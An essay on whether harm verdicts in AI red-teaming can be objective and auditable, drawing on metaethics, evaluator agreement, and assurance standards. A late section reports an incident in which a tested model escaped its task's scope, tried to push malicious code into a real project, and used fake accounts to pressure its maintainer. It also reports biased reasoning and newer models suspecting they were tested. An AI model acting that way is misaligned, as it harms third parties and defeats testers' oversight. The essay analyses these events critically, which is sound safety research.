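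McDowell insists that our view of what is valuable is "a work in progress", and that his theory must not imply that we already have everything right. The censor could therefore be mistaken, possibly because of his training. But McDowell gives outsiders no independent way to tell whether training has improved a person's judgement or reinforced a prejudice.

### Harm as something further

Non-naturalists think that moral facts are neither natural nor supernatural. Philosophers disagree about how to define the view but widely agree that G. E. Moore held it (Ridge 2025, *Moral Non-Naturalism*). Moore argued that we can always sensibly ask whether something with a given natural property, such as being pleasant, is good. Applied to harm, his argument suggests that "harmful" refers to a property that depends on an output's effects but isn't identical to any of them. Many naturalists answer that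 people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, although it was H2O all along.

If science can't detect moral properties, it is hard to see how anyone could find out about them. Russ Shafer-Landau answers that natural facts entirely constitute moral facts, but that we know moral facts by intuition and "reflective equilibrium", which means adjusting our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together. A red team does something similar when a hard case leads it to rewrite its policy. Some critics say Shafer-Landau's view makes him a naturalist after all. His answer makes moral facts less mysterious, but it doesn't explain why our intuitions should be accurate.

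### Relativism and error theory

For a relativist, a reply about safer injection could be harmful by Anthropic's standard and harmless by a needle exchange's. Every verdict then becomes something like a conformity claim, even if nobody names the criterion. Protagoras treated the wind this way, saying that it is cold for one person and warm for another, and neither in itself. Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, points out that the better relativism removes a conflict, the more puzzling it is that anyone thought there was one. He also thinks that people who meet another culture can't discover that "wrong" always meant "wrong by our standards". Before the meeting they had never thought of other standards, and afterwards they have to judge people who don't share theirs. Lasting disagreement doesn't force anyone to become a relativist either. McDowell argues that two people can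 disagree without either being at fault, because the truth may be out of reach for one or both of them.

Error theorists such as Mackie think that moral claims presuppose objective values and that there aren't any, so every verdict that condemns an output as harmful is untrue. Taken literally, this would reduce every red team's rate of harmful outputs to zero, even for a model that explains how to make nerve gas. An error theorist wouldn't find this reassuring, since the nerve gas would still kill people. She would probably tell the team to report how many recipes work and how many outputs breach its policy, because error theory doesn't affect either count. But to accept error theory, we would have to find its argument against objective values more convincing than the belief that helping someone to traffic children is harmful, and few philosophical arguments are that convincing.

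### What agreement would show

Williams thought science and ethics differ in how we could explain agreement, and that this difference matters more than how much agreement there is. When scientists agree, the best explanation may be that they have found out how things are. He saw no hope of such an explanation in ethics, at least for very general claims, even if everyone came to agree. Suppose every AI company has adopted the same definition of harm by 2035. A historian might explain this by shared regulations and staff moving between companies, without needing to mention what harm really is. Physicists' agreement about the charge of an electron has social causes too, but its best explanation also involves electrons.

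Williams allowed that ethical judgements can be true. He thought we can know things that aren't part of the "absolute conception" of the world, the description that any investigators could reach, however different they were from us. We know that grass is green, although creatures with different eyes might have no such concept, and a community can likewise know that somebody is a coward. But the science of colour vision explains why we see colours and shows that seeing them is a reliable way to get around the physical world. An explanation of why a community uses thick words like "coward" shows only that they help its members to get around that community, and whether people should live that way is a further ethical question.

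This led Williams to claim that reflection can destroy knowledge. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members never question their thick concepts. They apply these concepts carefully and correct their mistakes, so many of their judgements are knowledge. If they start to ask whether this is a good way to judge people, they may stop using some of the concepts and lose the knowledge that depended on them. His later example was chastity, a concept that modern societies have given up or drifted away from.

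In *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, A. W. Moore (2003) constructs an objection from Williams's own book on Descartes. If two people with different concepts both know things, it must be possible to understand how their knowledge fits into a single world. Working this out requires reflection, so their knowledge must be able to survive it. Moore replies on Williams's behalf that we can recognise knowledge without being able to share it. For example, we can see that people in 1960 knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon, but we can't make the same judgement now. Moore is more sceptical of Williams's idea that reflective people can't bring an abandoned concept back.

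Hilary Putnam accuses Williams of a blatant contradiction in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, a lecture in the Gifford Archives. Williams says that a remote society's judgements can be true, but also that terms of appraisal don't apply to its outlook if we could never adopt it. Putnam takes these terms to include "true". He also denies that science and ethics are separate enough for Williams's contrast between them. The Aztecs sacrificed people partly because they believed this would keep supernatural beings from becoming angry. Putnam asks why we can't call the sacrifices wrong if we can call that belief false.

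Putnam's example is a good reason not to excuse distant societies from moral judgement, but it doesn't show that moral agreement could have the same kind of explanation as scientific agreement. For red teams, the claim about reflection seems most relevant to words such as "indecent", which some people stop using once they question the morality behind them. People haven't stopped using "harmful" in this way. Williams also accepted that some vague moral beliefs would survive reflection, such as the belief that killing someone requires a special reason. A rule against handing out bomb recipes would probably survive too, though a rule against blunt language might not.

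### Repeating a test

If harm is a matter of fact, two evaluators who give different verdicts on the same case are like two thermometers that show different temperatures in the same room. At least one is wrong, unless the case is borderline, and more evaluators may help to show which.

Suppose three evaluators each judge 80% of outputs correctly and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. If the evaluators learned from the same labels and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, no more often than a single evaluator. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because most people haven't learned to notice the harm, the majority of three independent evaluators is right about 35% of the time,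 so consulting more of them makes the result worse.

Some outputs may have no correct verdict. Biologists can't always say whether a population belongs to an old species or to a new one evolving from it, and Boyd thinks a sharper definition would hide something true about evolution. He expects some moral questions to be like this. Earnest but useless bomb instructions might be an example, in which case neither Ana nor Ben is right. Boyd also considers researchers comparing medical treatments, who must judge which patients are healthier when medical theory doesn't settle it. He says they would try to settle the vague cases without favouring either treatment. A red team comparing two models could do the same by fixing its rule before seeing the outputs, or by reporting the comparison under both Ana's norm and Ben's.

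Realists can also explain why some verdicts deserve more weight. Boyd treats moral intuitions as trained judgements, like a scientist's sense of which explanation is plausible. When disabled annotators rate the harms closest to their own experience as more serious, a realist can say they notice something others miss. The annotators may still fail to persuade anyone because, as McDowell points out, being right doesn't guarantee an end to the dispute.

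A unanimous panel can be wrong. All eight of Wan and colleagues' evaluators counted the same 10 responses as successful attacks, but the published counts imply that the human annotator had rejected at least one of them. By her criterion they were all mistaken about it, though a realist would add that her criterion could be mistaken too.

In a more dramatic example, *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested small language models as graders, set up to grade the same response the same way every time. Such a grader could agree with a leading model on nearly four fifths of the responses and still under-report successful jailbreaks more than twentyfold, because it classed responses that complied as evasive. Rerunning the grader would have given the same result. A panel of similar graders might not have helped either, since all the models of that type and size under-reported compliance.

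### Checking an evaluator with other evaluators

Larger models and human annotators had judged some of the same material as the graders, which exposed the graders' mistakes. Those judges also need checking. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand where cultural norms apply, used GPT-5.5 as its judge. Two people labelled 200 responses as appropriate, evasive or harmful, and agreed with a kappa of 0.78. GPT-5.5's kappa with the final human labels was 0.72. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 on the full set changed no model's overall harm rate by more than 5.8 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst models was 22 points.

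This is good evidence that the gap doesn't depend on which of the two judges the researchers used. But each step compares one evaluator with another, so every figure could look just as good if the annotators and both models shared a blind spot.

Boyd would say that scientists are in much the same position. They judge their instruments by their theories and use the instruments to improve the theories. Nobody could compare the first thermometers with temperature itself, so people compared them with each other and with fixed points such as melting ice. Harm has some fixed points too. If people who follow a model's dosing advice end up in hospital, the advice was probably harmful, whatever the graders thought. Counting injuries could therefore expose many bad forecasts, but it couldn't show how serious an insult is compared with a burn, or whether mocking a church harms anyone.

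Boyd also accepts that reflective equilibrium leads towards the truth only if people start with beliefs that are roughly true in the right respects. Those beliefs needn't be close to the truth overall, since seventeenth-century theories of matter weren't. But a company whose first policy was wrong in those respects could revise it for years and end up with rules that are consistent and still mistaken.

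The science of vision can explain why a colour-blind person confuses red and green. Williams thought that no ethical theory could explain in this way why people hold the moral beliefs it counts as wrong. We can explain both a strict grader's verdicts and a lenient grader's by their upbringings, but neither explanation shows who is mistaken. Realists can point to signs of error that don't require taking sides, such as skipping half the transcript or having a financial stake in the result. These signs would rule out some graders, but they wouldn't settle a dispute between two who are careful, consistent and disinterested, and realists don't seem to have a good answer to that case.

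### Four readings of the same result

| | An expressivist might say | A naturalist might say | McDowell might say | A relativist might say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A replication fails | Someone misread the facts or slipped, or the evaluators accept different norms | At least one evaluator measured harm badly, unless the case is borderline | One evaluator may have missed what the output merits | Someone slipped, or both verdicts are true by different standards |
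| A panel is unanimous | The panel shares a norm, or its norms coincide here, and others may still reject the verdict | This is evidence of harm if the evaluators are reliable and their errors are independent | This is evidence if they have the right sensibility, but they could all be blind to something | The verdict is true by the panel's standard if they applied it correctly |
| People dispute the criterion | Their attitudes conflict, and they need moral argument | Much of the dispute is about what damages people's lives, which research can address | They need better judgement about what merits condemnation | Each side may be right by its own standard |

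Researchers could test some of these differences by observation. They could tell pairs of raters that they used different standards and ask whether each still thinks the other's verdict is false. If most said yes, this would count against the view that "harmful" means "harmful by my standards", though a relativist could reply that people misunderstand their own words. Boyd's theory includes claims about psychology and society, such as that the main human goods tend to support one another. Evidence that more friendship usually leaves people with less control over their lives would count against his theory, but not against realism in general. Naturalists who define harm by its effects should expect disputes to shrink as evidence about those effects builds up. If disputes about drug advice were just as wide after twenty years of good data on overdoses, that would be some evidence against this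 kind of naturalism, unless the remaining cases were borderline or the raters had ignored the data.

It is much harder to think of an observation that would separate expressivism from McDowell's view. Suppose every experienced tester came to condemn a certain type of reply after learning all about its effects. An expressivist could say the testers had come to share an attitude, and McDowell could say they had learned to see what the replies merit. Both would expect the same transcripts, ratings and number of injuries.

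## What can an auditor certify about a value-laden verdict?

Clients expect an auditor to sign an opinion, so she can't wait for philosophers to settle what harm is. Scientists who study health, poverty and well-being face a similar problem, because their findings also depend on value judgements. Alexandrova has proposed rules for handling this problem that are meant to work whether or not moral claims state facts.

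### Why keep mixed claims?

Alexandrova thinks scientists should go on making mixed claims, such as "safety training reduced the model's harmful outputs", because their value judgements improve as they learn more facts. For example, researchers who followed people after a divorce came to see it as a possible opportunity for growth and not only as a loss. That gave them a reason to study how people cope years later, as well as their shock and loneliness at the time. A rule keeping value judgements out of science would waste what these researchers learned.

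Alexandrova distinguishes mixed claims from six other ways values enter research, most of which have an equivalent in red teaming. People test models because they care about safety, and their values influence which harms they look for and how they treat participants. Values can also influence which of two explanations testers choose when both fit the evidence equally well, and how much evidence is enough. They can even lead a tester to hide an embarrassing result. But a team that had tested every possible request, knew the effects of every output for certain, and didn't mind how the results turned out would still need a standard of harm to say how many outputs were harmful.

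Alexandrova worries most about imposition and inattention. Researchers impose values when they use a definition that the people they study have good reason to reject. For example, some economists wanted to measure a nation's well-being by its balance of positive over negative emotions, and citizens who also care about kindness or justice could fairly object. Inattention means failing to notice a value judgement, as when a UK Treasury economist told a civil servant that cost–benefit analysis "is what evaluation means!" Red teams seem especially prone to inattention, since many of the papers Wan and colleagues reviewed never define harm.

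Under one common test of objectivity, moral and political values must not decide which hypotheses scientists accept. Mixed claims fail this test. If a researcher thinks that only virtuous people can flourish and builds this into her measure, she will find little well-being in a community of sociopaths, and her values will have partly determined that finding in advance. Similarly, a moderation tool with no category for misinformation will not detect a model's harmful fake news.

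Alexandrova suggests a weaker test. Once researchers have chosen their measures, their methods and the level of evidence they require, moral and political values should no longer influence whether they accept a claim. An auditor can check this fairly easily, for instance by comparing the date of the final criterion with the date of the first verdict. But a team could pass the test with a bad criterion, such as counting outputs that contain the word "hibiscus".

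### Three rules for objectivity

Alexandrova therefore adds three rules. The first is to make the value judgements explicit. Sometimes this takes a single sentence in the methods section. It is harder when researchers combine several indicators without a theory of what they indicate. Some measures of children's well-being combine infant mortality, vaccination and school attendance, though nobody thinks well-being consists of being vaccinated. Lists of harm categories often lack such a theory too. A prompt that lists fourteen factors, from animal abuse to incitement, doesn't show what makes them all harmful or what an unlisted harm would have to share with them. Alexandrova thinks researchers should be able to say, at least in outline, what they are trying to measure, and should acknowledge that others would define it differently.

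The second rule is to check whether the disagreement affects the result, as it sometimes does. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether money promotes well-being depends on which of these a study measures. A red team can run this check without new testing. Suppose three models each produce 1,000 responses to requests for bomb-making instructions. Ana still counts any earnest attempt as harmful, while Ben counts only steps that work.

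| | Working instructions | Earnest but useless instructions | Rate on Ana's criterion | Rate on Ben's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40 | 60 | 10% | 4% |
| Model Y | 50 | 20 | 7% | 5% |
| Model Z | 20 | 10 | 3% | 2% |

Z does best on both criteria, so the team can report this without deciding between Ana and Ben. But Ana judges X worse than Y and Ben judges it better, so the team can't say which of the two is safer without taking a side.

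Alexandrova's third rule, to consult the people concerned, applies in cases like X and Y. Her example is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which published possible measures of national well-being between 2010 and 2012 and asked the public what was missing and whether the balance was right. She would like to go further and hold deliberative polls, in which small groups hear from experts, discuss the options and try to agree. For research on well-being, the groups would include scholars with different theories, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who use it and a sample of the people the research may affect. A red team could similarly bring together its testers, chemists or nurses, the developers who will use the model, and people likely to be harmed by its mistakes.

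Alexandrova admits that such exercises are expensive and may not achieve much. The statistics office in her example dealt with experts' disagreements partly by including as many measures as it could. That works for a table of national statistics, but a red team that flagged every output somebody objected to would flag the advice on safer injection and many jokes. It therefore has to overrule some people, and consultation gives them a hearing but doesn't show that they were wrong.

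### Should the finding begin with "if"?

Alexandrova objects that conditional findings, which Nagel's followers prefer, devalue what scientists know about values. Holroyd replies that scientists can still say what they know. An economist can spend a page of her article defending her definition of welfare, as long as she makes clear that her conclusion depends on it. He adds that unconditional findings make researchers more likely to impose their values on others. If a community thinks welfare means getting what one wants, a researcher who measures how much its members enjoy themselves and reports the result simply as their "welfare" imposes her view on them.

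Alexandrova could answer that an "if" is misleading when nobody doubts the condition. Holroyd grants that conditional findings may suggest a controversy where there is a consensus. For example, "If helping someone traffic children is harmful, this model produced three harmful outputs" would make readers wonder whether the red team doubted the harm. Alexandrova could also say that newspapers will drop the "if" anyway. These are reasonable points about press releases, but an auditor's opinion is a formal document whose readers put up with odd sentences, so the auditor loses little by stating the condition.

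Holroyd also reports Uwe Peters's defence of Nagel, which says that researchers choose their definitions before the science begins, so the science itself can be free of values. Holroyd thinks this view of science is too narrow, since scientists make these choices as part of their work. An auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a poor criterion misleads readers just as badly if the team chose it before the research began.

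### Objective in which sense?

A certificate may call an evaluation "objective" without explaining what that means. In 2004, Douglas distinguished eight senses of the word, in three groups. The first group concerns finding out how things are, for example by getting the same answer from several independent methods. The second concerns how an individual thinks, and includes refusing to let a wish take the place of evidence. The third concerns how people work together, and includes procedures that give the same result whoever carries them out, simple agreement within a group, and agreement reached after members have criticised one another's reasons.

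An evaluation can be objective in one of these senses and not in others. A list of refusal phrases gives the same verdict no matter who runs the program, but it is a rather poor measure of harm itself. Three graders who agree immediately may share a blind spot that an argument would have exposed. Alexandrova's rules belong mainly to the third group. She wants values to be chosen through a process that is open, legitimate and hard for any one group to capture, which gives the community some reason to trust the result. An auditor can examine such a process even if she can't examine harmfulness directly.

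### What auditors expect of a criterion

Accountants already have rules about criteria in ISAE 3000, the main international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board last revised it fully in 2013. It covers jobs such as checking whether a company has followed its own privacy policy. Before accepting the work, the practitioner must determine whether the criteria are suitable, meaning that they have five characteristics, all of which apply to red teaming.

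| Characteristic | What the criterion must do | A red-team criterion that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Produce results that help the intended readers make decisions | "Contains the word 'hibiscus'" |
| Complete | Leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | A moderation policy with no category for misinformation, in a test of fake news |
| Reliable | Let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | "Harmful", with each crowdworker free to decide what it means |
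| Neutral | Produce results free from bias | A propaganda test that covers only one government's claims |
| Understandable | Produce results that the intended readers can understand | "Whatever Llama Guard 3 flags" |

A rule against giving out bomb recipes expresses a value judgement, but it can still be neutral in the accountants' sense if it applies equally to every company's model. The standard also excludes vague expectations and one person's experiences as criteria, which would rule out a good deal of published red teaming.

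The characteristics that make a criterion suitable can conflict. Counting a response's steps to decide whether it "facilitates" a crime is very reliable but not very relevant. ISAE 3000 leaves the balance to professional judgement. It also defines relevance and completeness by what the intended readers need, so a criterion may suit a company that sells software to chemists but not one that runs a homework app. This makes suitability easier to assess than harm in general, but it still requires a value judgement, because the homework app's auditor has to decide which omissions would matter to a reasonable parent.

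Under the standard, practitioners may presume that a criterion is suitable if a law prescribes it, unless something indicates otherwise. The same applies to criteria from recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent due process, if the criteria are relevant to the readers' needs. The accountants and Alexandrova have similar reasons for trusting a criterion, since both consider how people arrived at it. A company's own usage policy gets no such presumption, so the auditor has to assess for herself whether its criteria are suitable.

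### Two opinions

An auditor of red-team verdicts could be giving either of two opinions. The first is that outputs breach the criterion, for example that 53 of 1,000 responses breach a company's policy as it stood on 1 June. The second is that the criterion is suitable, for example that the policy is an adequate standard of harm for schools deciding whether to buy the model. ISAE 3000 treats suitability mostly as a condition for taking on the work. For a word as disputed as "harmful", it would be better for the auditor to put the second opinion in writing, with reasons.

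Other auditors can try to reproduce the first opinion by rerunning the requests, rescoring the saved responses or bringing in a different evaluator, all under the same criterion. If they get a very different count, somebody has made a mistake, the model's answers vary a lot, or the criterion is too vague to audit. Repeating the test under a different criterion bears on the second opinion. It shows how much the result depends on the criterion, but not which criterion is right. Another auditor might consider the same arguments, consult the same people and still reasonably disagree.

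Giving the first opinion with authority requires competence and access. A chemist is a better judge than an accountant of whether a recipe meets a clause about working explosives, but neither can judge a response the company won't let them read. If the clause mentions "harm", its drafters may be the best guide to what they meant, although they may not agree with each other.

Authority over the second opinion, on whether the standard is adequate, is more divided. A company can decide what its policy forbids and a legislature can make a standard binding, but neither can make a standard adequate by adopting it. Other people have relevant knowledge. Nurses, for example, know what happens to people who follow advice about injecting drugs. The people likely to suffer from a model's mistakes have a claim to be heard, and they may know things about those mistakes that testers don't. The auditor has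 no special authority to judge how serious one kind of harm is compared with another, so if she thinks the standard is right, readers should treat her view as one informed person's argument.

An auditor can still certify several facts that bear on fitness without defining harm. She can report whether the company consulted the people it says it consulted, whether it published their objections, and whether its ranking of models stays the same when the criterion changes.

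Philosophers disagree about how much room science should have for an opinion like the second. Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, argues against Douglas that values can play a direct role without turning into wishful thinking, because making a good ethical case takes discipline and isn't the same as saying what one would like to be true. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, would minimise the influence of values when scientists accept or reject claims. He thinks defenders of value-laden science haven't properly answered one traditional reason for doing so, which is respect for the autonomy of those who use the results. Keeping the two opinions separate partly satisfies both positions. Readers who want to apply their own values can use the first opinion and ignore the second, and the second can be held to the kind of discipline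 Lewens describes.

A certificate containing only the first opinion would be easy to abuse. Suppose 30 of the 53 breaches concern drugs. If the company deletes the criterion's clause on drugs, the breach rate falls from 5.3% to 2.3% without any change in the model, and an honest auditor would have to certify the new figure. So she should at least report what the criterion leaves out and whether it has changed since the last audit.

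### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in July 2026 that one of its tests had gone wrong. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general release models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), written for the institute, describes the most serious run, in which the model tried and failed to get malicious code accepted into a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted the code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

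Anthropic and UK AISI published separate investigations in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". UK AISI's summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), describes it as "a serious incident" although "no real-world harm was caused". These statements need different kinds of support.

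| Statement | Kind | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| The model created fake accounts | Event | The logs |
| Mythos 5 took "unsanctioned actions" in nine of 43 runs | Event judged against a criterion | The logs and a record of what the testers had permitted |
| It showed "motivated reasoning" | Thick description | The transcripts, comparisons with other models, and a view on what counts as a motive |
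| "A severe form of dishonesty" | Thick description | Evidence of whether the model treated the maintainer as real, and a view on what honesty requires |
| "No real-world harm was caused" | Overall verdict | A search for consequences, and a criterion of harm |
| "A serious incident" | Overall verdict | A view on how bad a failed attack is |

Even counting the events requires a rule. The institute reviewed 122 runs involving several models and found unsanctioned actions in ten of them. It listed 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To reach that total, somebody had to decide whether several fake accounts count as one action or several. The count of ten runs is more robust, because a run with unsanctioned actions counts once, however many it contains.

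Anthropic defines "unsanctioned" actions as those that went beyond the intended scope of the evaluation, so the verdict is a claim about whether the model's actions conformed to that scope. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, according to the institute, nobody had instructed the models to avoid the internet. The testers may therefore have relied partly on an expectation they never wrote down. The verdict still seems right, because hardly anyone would take internet access as permission to attack a stranger. However, an auditor should distinguish "the model exceeded what the testers intended" from "the model broke a rule it had been given", because only a record of the instructions could support the second claim.

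The institute's case for "motivated reasoning" rests on experiments that others could repeat. Its researchers replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet access. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even after all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples.

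They also listed 15 types of justification that they considered clearly invalid. For instance, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which a human programmer might just as easily keep. Calling this inference bad is an evaluation of evidence rather than conduct, and people with quite different morals should agree on it.

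Calling the model's reasoning "motivated" claims more than calling it biased. The researchers use the word because Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The second reason is weak because the maintainer was real. A bad argument that the maintainer was real would have reached a true conclusion, so the researchers may have been less likely to notice it. One-sided mistakes could also come from a habit learned in exercises where everything is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues regard their evidence about causes as fairly indirect, since they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model. The experiments support the claim that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing better than they support any particular explanation of that bias.

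Anthropic's word "dishonesty" is also hard to certify because it depends on whether the model thought it was misleading a real person. Inventing people to mislead somebody is normally dishonest, but lying to a character in a video game isn't. In August the institute didn't yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". The later experiments make it less plausible that the model thought the maintainer was fictional, but they don't rule it out. The model gave its more accurate answers when questioned separately, and across the models the institute replayed, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

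Someone could accept all of this and still prefer the word "reckless", because the model ignored good evidence that the maintainer was real. Others might reply that talking oneself into a convenient belief is a form of dishonesty. An auditor can certify that the model used fake identities and report the evidence about how it treated the maintainer. Choosing between "reckless" and "dishonest" depends partly on what honesty requires, and "severe" adds a judgement of degree. Anthropic used the harsher word about its own product, which is some evidence of candour but doesn't make the word correct.

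The institute's statements about harm became stronger over time. Willison (2026) quotes its August technical report as saying that "to the best of our knowledge" no real-world harm resulted, and Bot Mutiny quotes it as saying that its investigations "have not evidenced" any. Both are roughly what accountants call limited assurance, in which the practitioner reports only that nothing has come to her attention to suggest a problem. The October statement was "No real-world harm was caused". The stronger wording may reflect two more months of investigation, but an auditor would want to know what the institute had looked for.

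She would also have to ask what counts as harm. A maintainer who spends an evening dealing with invented strangers is slightly worse off than if they had left him alone. If "harmful" means likely to lead to harm, as it usually does in red-team reports, the malicious code was harmful even though nobody accepted it.

In 100 simulated scenarios, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5. An auditor with the transcripts could certify these percentages today, but not that the newer models are better aligned, meaning that they more reliably act as intended. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. That suspicion could explain their better results. The institute says it can't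 confidently tell which explanation is right, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about it.

Both investigators had a stake in the result. Anthropic made the model, and the institute designed the test and acknowledged that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Only a few researchers at the two organisations could analyse the unredacted transcripts, so readers of the published reports can't check the counts. The institute is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. For some other incidents in its own testing, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement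 runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Access on these terms is probably the most realistic way to reproduce verdicts about outputs that are too sensitive to publish.

### What current rules require

Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. These steps carry out voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

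An auditor who starts work in December won't yet have the January minimum standards to audit against. She could use the company's own policies in the meantime, but then the company is choosing both the auditor and the criterion. The January standards may not solve this, because a standard for internal controls can require a company to write down a policy, follow it and keep records without settling what the policy should forbid. A company could fully meet such a standard and still have a poor definition of harm.

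A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaves open who is qualified to judge. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, and that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Licensing would help with the first opinion, because an exam can test whether someone knows how to draw a sample or measure an evaluator's error rate, but it is harder to see what exam would qualify someone to give the second.

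The European Union's AI Act legally requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines the risks these tests should look for partly by their "negative effects" on public health, safety and fundamental rights. "Negative" means little more than "bad", so somebody has to turn it into a specific criterion before an evaluator can apply it.

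The Commission's first cases may show how it does this. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly this month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission might never have to decide how harmful the agents' conduct was.

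### What a reproducible report should disclose

Another team can repeat a red-team evaluation, and argue with it properly, only if the report includes the following:

- the full text of the criterion, with its version and date, and whether "harm" in it means actual harm or what the drafters would count as harm
- who chose the criterion, whom they consulted, which objections remain, and which harms it leaves out
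- the exact model, its instructions and tools, what the testers permitted it to do, and any safeguards they switched off
- the requests and where they came from, the number of tries for each, and the settings that control how random the answers are
- every response with its verdict, including any the evaluator marked as unsure, or the terms on which outsiders can see the responses if they are too dangerous to publish
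- the evaluator's version, prompt and cut-off, and its error rates for each model compared
- how often human labellers agreed before they discussed their answers, and what expertise they had
- the results under at least one rival criterion that informed critics would accept
- who paid the auditor, what she was unable to see, and whether she is certifying the count, the criterion or both
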